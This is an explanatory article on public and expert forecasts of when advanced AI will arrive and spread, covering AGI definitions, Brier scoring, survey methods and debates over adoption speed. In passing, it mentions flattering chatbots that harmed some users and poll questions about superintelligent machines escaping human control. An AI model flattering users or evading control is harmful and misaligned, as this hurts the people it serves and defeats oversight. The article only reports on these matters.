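# Public and Expert Forecasts of When Advanced AI Will Enter Society, and How Far to Trust Hunches

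## Terms and measures needed to read a forecast

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and how quickly people and institutions will then adopt them. Pollsters, academic researchers, company executives and specialist forecasters publish dates. Most dates refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most or all human intellectual work, though nearly every source sets a different threshold. Published answers range from "it already exists" to "never", and few include reasoning that an outsider could check.

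Two forecasts of AGI from 2026 differ by about two decades. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, told the Wall Street Journal in October that he expects AGI within two to three years. Mint also ran the profile, under the title *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked about AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer was 2050.

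Some of the gap of more than twenty years between Hassabis and the panel is probably disagreement about technology, but they were also answering different questions. Hassabis means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the test he proposes for it, which is whether an AI that had only the knowledge available up to 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The panel was asked about a commercial product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what the human labour would cost. A laboratory system that passed the Einstein test could still be too expensive to meet the panel's definition, which also doesn't require a product to produce new theories of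 physics.

The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI, so defined, will exist before 2100. Panelists first gave the chance of that (the median expert said 80%), and then gave a year on the assumption that it would happen. If those medians were one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the year of even odds would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Hassabis attached no probability to his window, so "within two to three years" might mean 55% or 95%.

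### A forecast as a spread over years

A forecast date summarizes probability spread over many years, with some left for "never". For example, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This puts a quarter of the probability on the years up to 2027, a quarter on 2027 to 2034, a quarter on 2034 to 2045, and the last quarter on later years or never. The spread is longer on the late side, with seven years between the 25% and 50% marks and eleven between the 50% and 75% marks. The LEAP experts' forecast is also longer on the late side, with 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

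A person's median forecast is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance. For the blogger, that is 2034. The median need not be the most likely year, and it is not a deadline. A reader who remembers only "2034" may call the forecast wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, even though the blogger gave that outcome a 50% chance. This is why AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, advises against summarizing a survey as one median year. It suggests giving two years with their probabilities instead, such as a 20% chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

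A group's median, unlike one person's, is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. If five people have personal medians of 2030, 2032, 2050, 2090 and 2100, the group median is 2050, although four of the five gave a different year. It would also be 2050 if all five had said 2050, so the group median alone doesn't show how much people disagree.

Some surveys instead average whole forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three points on their own spread, and the researchers fit a curve to each person's points and average the curves. The group's date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. If one person gives AGI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040 even though neither person's own 50% year is 2040. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,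 Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025), which reports that survey, gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, provided science continues undisrupted. The twenty years between those dates reflect both each researcher's own uncertainty and the differences between researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated the two for LEAP's experts and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all the panel's questions.

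### Resolution, and why AGI needs a test

Resolution means settling a forecast question by a stated test, so that the forecast can be scored. On many subjects this is routine. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running comparison of human and machine forecasters, draws questions from public databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure by a set date. When that date comes, the researchers look up the count.

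There is no such count for checking "AGI by 2030". In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% answered that it already exists, while 3.9% thought it could never be built. A sample of 103 is too small to estimate either share precisely, but it is enough to show that informed people who read the same definition in the same week disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Company leaders disagree too. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might open the AGI era.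 A month later, Hassabis put AGI two to three years away.

Small changes in how an event is defined can move its forecast date a long way. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2042. The 50% year for full automation of labour (FAOL), when every occupation could be fully automated, was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, concludes that substantial disagreement remains even among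 people who share a definition and look at the same data.

One remedy is to write down a technical test in advance, as the forecasting platform Metaculus does for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the Metaculus test both too strict and too lax. The test requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. It also leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so an AI could pass without being able to do most of those jobs.

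LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. This copes better with surprises, but it means the forecaster is predicting what a panel will think. Suppose a question asks what share of panelists will later say that progress was rapid, and an expert answers 30%. She may be nearly certain that progress will not be rapid but expect a minority to say otherwise, so her 30% is not a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported answers of this kind as plain probabilities when it launched the panel, and corrected the text after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

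### Scoring: the Brier score, calibration and discrimination

Once a yes/no question has resolved, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the baseline for an uninformed guess.

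Karger and colleagues note that the score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes. If she believes q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. If she believes 80%, for example, she expects a score of 0.16 from stating 80% and 0.20 from stating 100%.

The same rule can score a forecast of a date if the forecast is split into yes/no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Suppose AGI by the blogger's definition arrived in 2031. His 25% for 2027 would score 0.0625, his 50% for 2034 would score 0.25, and his 75% for 2045 would score 0.0625. Hassabis's "soon" can't be scored this way because it doesn't specify a probability. If 2029 ends without AGI, a forecaster who had meant a 55% chance by then would score about 0.30 and one who had meant 95% would score about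 0.90, and Hassabis's wording is consistent with either.

A Brier score combines two skills, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Three invented forecasters, each facing ten questions of which five turn out "yes", can illustrate the difference.

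| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | What happened | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | Five of the ten | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | Four of the first five, one of the others | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| Cara | 60% on five, 40% on five | All of the first five, none of the others | Poor: far too timid | Perfect | 0.16 |

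Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between the ten cases. Cara's probabilities are wrong, but she sorted every case correctly. A reader who knew she was habitually underconfident could move her 60% towards 100% and do better than with Ben's forecasts. The reader would need her track record to make that correction.

AGI forecasts have hardly any track record. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, but the first arrival of AGI will resolve only one question. The longest questions in *ForecastBench* run for ten years, while the LEAP median is 24 years away. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

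### Who forecasts, and from what

Members of the public answer polls and, in LEAP, the same questions as the experts. Most have no special knowledge of AI, but their expectations matter for how people will receive it. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have published at leading conferences and journals. About 10% of those invited to the latest round replied, and the researchers who ran it suspect that it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

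Company leaders see unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and audiences to persuade. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, but their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions and shorter periods. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket combine the estimates of whoever takes part. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus participants are unusually interested in AI.

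Any of these forecasters can offer a hunch or an explicit model. A hunch is a forecast, with or without a number, whose holder gives no derivation that another person could check. It may be good or bad, and it may come with reasons. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten gives arguments for earlier and later dates but no rule for turning them into 25%, 50% and 75%, so a critic cannot recompute those figures. LEAP's panelists had written 1.7 million words of rationale by the time Murphy and colleagues analysed them, but most of their long-range figures are probably hunches too.

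An explicit model is a forecast derived from stated inputs by stated rules, so others can change an input and rerun it. An older example is the Direct Approach model from the research group Epoch, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) would need, and when developers might have that much. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The same post warns that those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff, so the modellers' own forecasts may differ from the model's.

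Many recent forecasts, both hunches and models, rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. A time horizon must be given with its success rate, because a model that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time will complete longer ones 50% of the time. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Such questions appeal to forecasters in large part because they resolve within months. Extending a forecast from hours of software work to every non-physical occupation requires further assumptions that METR's chart does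 not provide.

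## What it means for advanced AI to enter society

A forecast that "AI will transform work by 2030" could refer to any of four events: a developer has a model with the necessary capability, a company sells a product that uses it, people and firms use the product widely, or their use changes employment, output or personal relationships. The first event is arrival, and adoption is the process that leads from a product's sale to its wide use. Popular forecasts often give a single year for all four events.

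Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, gives a simple example from legal work in which a new language model comes out, then a legal research tool that runs on it, and then large numbers of law firms adopt the tool. Cheaper legal advice would be a fourth event, and it might never happen. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that law is so competitive that both sides may spend any time they save on fighting each other harder.

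People don't always use a product that is available to them. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, a design change that led people to use a kind of model they already had.

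The events can also happen out of order. *The pause before the gale*, a newsletter post on AI and the economy, describes investors selling software and data stocks after Anthropic released plugins for legal, finance and sales work. Share prices fell before most firms could have tried the plugins.

### Four routes into use

AI enters society as a tool when a person stays in charge of a task and gives the model part of it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

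An agent carries out work over many steps, with varying amounts of human checking. The use of agents has gone furthest inside the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but the figure measures work done and not just access.

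People can use AI companions without an employer's approval or a redesigned workflow, so these products can change relationships soon after they go on sale. A forecast that covers only jobs and output would miss this change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the spread of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. Many people had predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but this had not happened by September 2025.

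AI can also be built into a social media feed or a hospital's record system, where the people it affects may not know it is there. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a medical example. The health software company Epic supplied hospitals with a sepsis prediction tool that did not work as advertised. It had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem.

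With so many routes, adoption can look almost complete or hardly begun, depending on what someone counts.

| Measure | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | August 2024 | 40% | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Share of US work hours involving generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Firms using AI regularly | Late 2025 | About 10% | *The pause before the gale* |
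| Anthropic's merged code written by its own model, Claude | November 2026 | More than 90% | *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* |

The first two rows come from the same study. They differ so much because most of the people who used generative AI used it infrequently. The figure for firms, originally from Morgan Stanley, is about a year old and has probably risen since. It doesn't measure how much of each firm's work involves AI. Anthropic reported its own figure, which is a poor guide to the average employer because Anthropic has expert staff and early access to its own models.

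### A model that can do a job but may not

Suppose a developer sells a model that reads medical scans as accurately as a good radiologist, at a tenth of the cost. No hospital lets it sign a report, because the regulator hasn't approved it or because no insurer will cover its mistakes. Machines can now do the work, but the hours of radiology they do and the number of radiologists hospitals employ haven't changed. It would be equally reasonable to call a forecast of "AI radiologists by 2030" right or wrong.

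It is also hard to know whether a model can do a job before anyone has tried using it for that job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling and applying memorized material, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score revealed very little about whether the model could practise law. They think the only sure way to test a model's usefulness is to build the application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. Until a hospital does that, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is unused because it isn't permitted or because it isn't good enough. A supervised trial would help to distinguish these explanations, as would a change of rules in one country.

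In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously overtake them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the prediction. The clinic adopted AI widely without the fall in employment that his forecast implied.

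Regulation may not fully explain such cases, because a job usually involves more than its best-known task. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect and repair the vehicle, secure loads, keep food at the right temperature, deal with customers and do paperwork. Even without legal limits, a system that drives perfectly on the highway could do only part of that job.

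### Why "all tasks" and "all jobs" get different dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers only about the capability stage, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns every occupation. Both definitions exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

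*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, in which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The 10% dates were only ten years apart. In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the gap between the 50% dates had narrowed from 69 years to a still large 56 (2042 against 2098), according to Portfolio.

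The forecasts also put FAOL after HLMI, which is the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It might even come earlier, since many tasks people do aren't part of any occupation.

Grace and colleagues offer some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Wars or bans could delay FAOL, but respondents would have to think them quite likely for this alone to explain the 69-year gap. The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They had therefore just thought about a job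 that is hard to automate, which the HLMI group had not been prompted to do.

Respondents may also have forecast adoption, despite the instruction. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions in a way that "task" does not. If so, part of the gap reflects an expectation that firms and governments will be slow to hand jobs over to AI. The published answers don't show how large that part would be.

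The later date, 2116, is also less reliable than it looks. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed times ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date is 93 years away, well beyond those points, so for these respondents it depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted to their answers. It would be safer to summarize the forecast as "a long way off" than to give a specific year.

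Different people appear to have answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, after random assignment, so the difference between the dates doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Someone who answered both might have noticed the problem and changed one of the dates. But random assignment should produce two groups with similar opinions, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions. The HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after a year of AI progress, and changing the question moved the date about five times as much. The researchers' beliefs about machines doing everything people do are not firm enough to produce one date.

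A third set of answers gives some support to the earlier date. The researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance during their time in it. At the same rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each answer covered only one research area, and human-level performance in every area would not necessarily mean that machines could do every job.

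### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology advances quickly. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, including changes to organizations and laws). Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not remove the delays in the later stages. They therefore told readers not to become more convinced of their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or less convinced when the next model impressed them.

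The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely registered in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little efficiency until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also required different hiring, training and management. Industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

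AI faces some of the same delays. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading, and each firm may have to find out for itself what works. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to expand use cautiously. The game-playing system AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but that took more than two decades because nobody could safely put millions of unproven cars on the road.

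Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there will be a single moment when most of the economy becomes automatable. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines don't yet do, so the set of "economically valuable tasks" in many definitions of AGI keeps changing. *At a glance*, a summary of their essays, concludes that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

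They have since kept the argument but said more explicitly what could defeat it. In their 2025 guide, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs, and explained why the prospect did not greatly worry him. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) again predicted that human and organizational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities would. It also announced a research organization that will study such bottlenecks and the prospects of self-improvement.

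The historical argument is strong against forecasts that the whole economy will change within a year or two of a breakthrough, but much weaker as a source of dates. Narayanan and Kapoor have not attached probabilities to their view, and they decline when other forecasters ask them to describe 2035 or 2045. Their "decades" could mean 20 years or 60, and the history of electrification gives no basis for choosing between them. Their timing is therefore also a hunch, though it has much more argument behind it than most.

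*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of their points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption in dangerous settings, but argues that they still understate AI's impact because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That could be true even if the change took fifty years, so the objection doesn't address the argument about speed.

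### Whether capable AI would speed its own adoption

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenges the argument that advanced AI will spread slowly. He argues that companies adopting computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and many didn't want to hire all those people. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs could also do this work. It could connect itself to the company's systems and plan the training of the human staff. On this view, electricity is a poor precedent because people had to redesign factories to use it.

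How far this works depends on what causes the delays. Some come from work that an AI might do. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit its models into their business, and a better model could take over part of that work. Other delays come from the need for permission or coordination, or from the time that real-world trials take. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. A more capable AI would not by itself get the necessary institutions to agree.

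Alexander accepts much of this, and attributes almost all of his probability of a delay longer than ten years to regulation. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years, and he expects AI to start in jobs that need no approval and build up a safety record there. The disagreement is partly about how much of the economy resembles software and how much resembles air traffic control. The figures from inside AI companies support Alexander's view of software, where agents can test their work quickly and the employer is keen to use them, but they are hardly evidence about hospitals.

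The two sides also disagree about whether people are adopting AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the PC. They add that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use, so AI adoption could be slower. Alexander relies partly on revenue, which he says has grown faster for AI companies than it did for PC companies at the same stage. This partly answers the objection, because people who have only tried a free chatbot once don't add to revenue.

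### Adding a delay to an arrival date

Alexander's June 2026 forecast is unusual in giving separate probabilities for when AGI will arrive and how long it will then take to spread. His median date for AGI is 2034. He calls the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and he shortened that to ten to allow for AI's faster start.

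He gives no 75% figure for the gap, because he thinks that by then other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. One such change is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, which he gives a 50% chance of arriving within four years after AGI. In most of the futures he imagines, AI passes the best humans before ordinary firms have finished adopting the AI that matched them. This is a large part of his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI.

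Adding Alexander's two medians, 2034 and ten years, gives 2044, which is not generally the year by which wide use has a 50% chance. In an invented example based loosely on his figures, AGI arrives in 2027, 2034 or 2045, each equally likely, and wide use follows 3, 10 or 25 years later, also equally likely. Alexander gives no figure for the longest gap, so the 25 is made up. If the gap is independent of the arrival date, there are nine equally likely dates for wide use.

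| Arrival | Gap of 3 years | Gap of 10 years | Gap of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 2037 | 2052 |
| 2034 | 2037 | 2044 | 2059 |
| 2045 | 2048 | 2055 | 2070 |

In order, the dates are 2030, 2037, 2037, 2044, 2048, 2052, 2055, 2059 and 2070, so the median is 2048. Four of the nine fall in or before 2044, so the chance of wide use by then is 44%. The sum of the medians, 2044, is too early because both forecasts extend further above their medians than below them. If the forecasts were symmetrical, say 2027, 2034 or 2041 for arrival and 3, 10 or 17 years for the gap, the median would be 2044.

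The assumption that the arrival date and the gap are independent matters too. If recursive self-improvement brought AGI early, the same rapid progress might produce AI that was very good at getting itself adopted, so early arrival would go with a short gap. In the extreme case, the only possible dates would be 2030, 2044 and 2070. But a late arrival would give firms and regulators more years to prepare with weaker systems, so the gap might then be short. Pairing the dates that way gives 2044, 2048 and 2052. The same six inputs can therefore give a range of 40 years or eight, depending on how arrival and adoption are related, which hardly anyone who publishes a date has stated.

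## What the public expects

Pollsters have often asked whether people like AI, fear it or want it regulated. Fewer surveys cover what people think will happen, and only a handful cover when. Answers in that handful range from two years to never, and much of that range probably comes from differences in how pollsters asked the question.

### Six developments in Sweden

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports one of the most detailed surveys to ask both whether people expect AI to lead to particular developments and when. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden, and 1,026 answered, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. For each of six developments, respondents chose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no "don't know" option. Those who chose "will lead to" then picked one of six periods, from less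 than one year to more than 20 years.

| Development | Expect it at all | Expect it within ten years | Middle answer among those who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% | 6–10 years |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 6–10 years |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | About 10 years |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 6–10 years |
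| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 33.9% | 9.5% | About 15 years |
| Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 11–15 years |

The last two columns come from adding up the shares that Fors Connolly and colleagues give for each period. They write in their abstract that respondents projected human-level AI "beyond 20 years", but only about a fifth of those who expected it chose that period. The median answer in that group was 11–15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. The group was a minority, however, and the median across everyone who answered was "never". A newspaper could accurately report either that most Swedes think AI will never do every job, or that most Swedes who do expect this expect it within 15 years.

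Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into three groups by their yes and no answers. They left out the question about AI doing all jobs, because that outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Almost all the optimists (46.7% of respondents) expected medical advances and 60% expected better living standards, while only 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% an uncontrollable superintelligence. Most of the ambivalent group (42.2%) also expected medical advances, but about two thirds or more of the group expected each of the three bad outcomes. The sceptics (11.2%) mostly expected neither the good outcomes nor the bad ones. A third of them expected medical advances, and none expected better living standards.

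People with more education were more likely to be optimists, but neither education nor gender was clearly related to the dates people gave. Older respondents gave somewhat earlier dates for unemployment and superintelligence, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later dates for superintelligence. All these links were weak. The dates were, however, related to one another. For example, someone who put human-level AI late usually put superintelligence late as well. That could reflect a considered view of how fast AI is moving, or just a habit of ticking boxes near the same end of the scale.

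### More people expected superintelligence than human-level AI

In the table, 33.9% of respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while 28.4% expected AI that could do every job. Nearly the same people answered both questions, so at least about one in twenty must have expected the first and ruled out the second. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

The two answers are logically compatible. An AI might escape human control without being able to do a nurse's or a plumber's work, and a respondent who thought of one job that machines could never do had good reason to answer "will not". But the question covered the whole future. Superintelligent machines could presumably help design better robots, so it is odd to be confident both that they will appear and that no machine will ever do the remaining jobs.

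A more likely explanation is that people approached the two questions differently. The phrase "all types of jobs" prompts people to look for exceptions. Machines outwitting their makers are easy to picture because the story is familiar, and people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. Answers about superintelligence also seem to have depended on whether people thought AI would turn out badly, since 65% of the ambivalent group expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with only 11% of the optimists. The two groups' answers should have been closer if people had been judging only what machines will be able to do.

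Question wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In the AI Impacts surveys, they predicted that all occupations would be automated decades after machines could do all tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their own question resembles the one about occupations, and suggest that this wording may have made their respondents more sceptical.

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reports an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. In the survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two seem to conflict. Some of them may have had a consistent view, since "somewhat likely" is vague and a machine might be hard to control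 without being smarter than people. Others probably agreed with whichever statement they were shown, as survey respondents often do.

The 28.4% figure is the share of Swedes who said yes to one demanding sentence, so it does not measure how many believe that human-level AI is possible. A different sentence could easily have produced a different figure.

### Americans asked for dates

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published the results. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that could do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human at each. This is an easier standard than the AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI. Respondents' median estimates of the probability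 that such machines would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* also combines these answers using AI Impacts' curve-averaging method. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 when the same method was applied to AI researchers surveyed in 2016. Members of the public with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, with a median of 73% for 2068, but their answers were much closer to the public's than to the researchers'.

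Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the different definitions could explain a 35-year gap. They cite a 2017 pilot survey that they say used the researchers' definition and found similarly early dates. But the wording they print for the pilot describes AI with "the intelligence of an average human being". The researchers had forecast when machines would beat all humans at all tasks, which is much harder. So the pilot doesn't show how much of the gap came from the definitions.

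In 2023, Americans gave even earlier dates in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to the moral status of AI. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the median American expected AGI in two years, and both "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" in five. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in nearly nine years.

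AIMS didn't define these terms because the institute wanted to record what the public took them to mean. That is reasonable, but it makes the dates hard to use. Many people in the field treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, yet respondents put them three years apart. We can't tell from the survey what respondents thought "general" meant. Their forecast of 2025 was sensible, and perhaps late, if they meant a chatbot that can talk about anything, but it was wrong if they meant a machine that could replace most workers.

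Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey in which 2,000 American adults answered questions commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read long descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each, they could say that it already existed, choose a period for its arrival, or answer "never" or "not sure". Very few answered "never" for either, and respondents expected Superhuman AI much later than Expert-level AI.

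On a separate question about how events would unfold, 75% thought that developers would build Expert-level AI and 67% thought they would build Superhuman AI. Unlike the Swedish figures, these are in the order one would expect, perhaps partly because respondents were given definitions. But respondents also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on Expert-level AI, and that companies including Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build Superhuman AI. Someone who has just read this is less likely to say that nobody will ever build either one. Respondents didn't accept everything they read, however. Few agreed that Superhuman AI could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks, although they had read that many researchers think so.

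### Polls about the next few years

Most of the newest polls ask about change over a vague period or give no period. Fox News (2026) polled 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March and found that 53% expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023, while another 34% expected "some" change. In the same poll, 53% said that AI was not very useful or not at all useful in their own daily lives, so at least some of those who expected a lot of change were not basing this on their own experience. The question doesn't separate the arrival of new capabilities from their adoption, and a voter who expected only more fake videos could have chosen "a lot".

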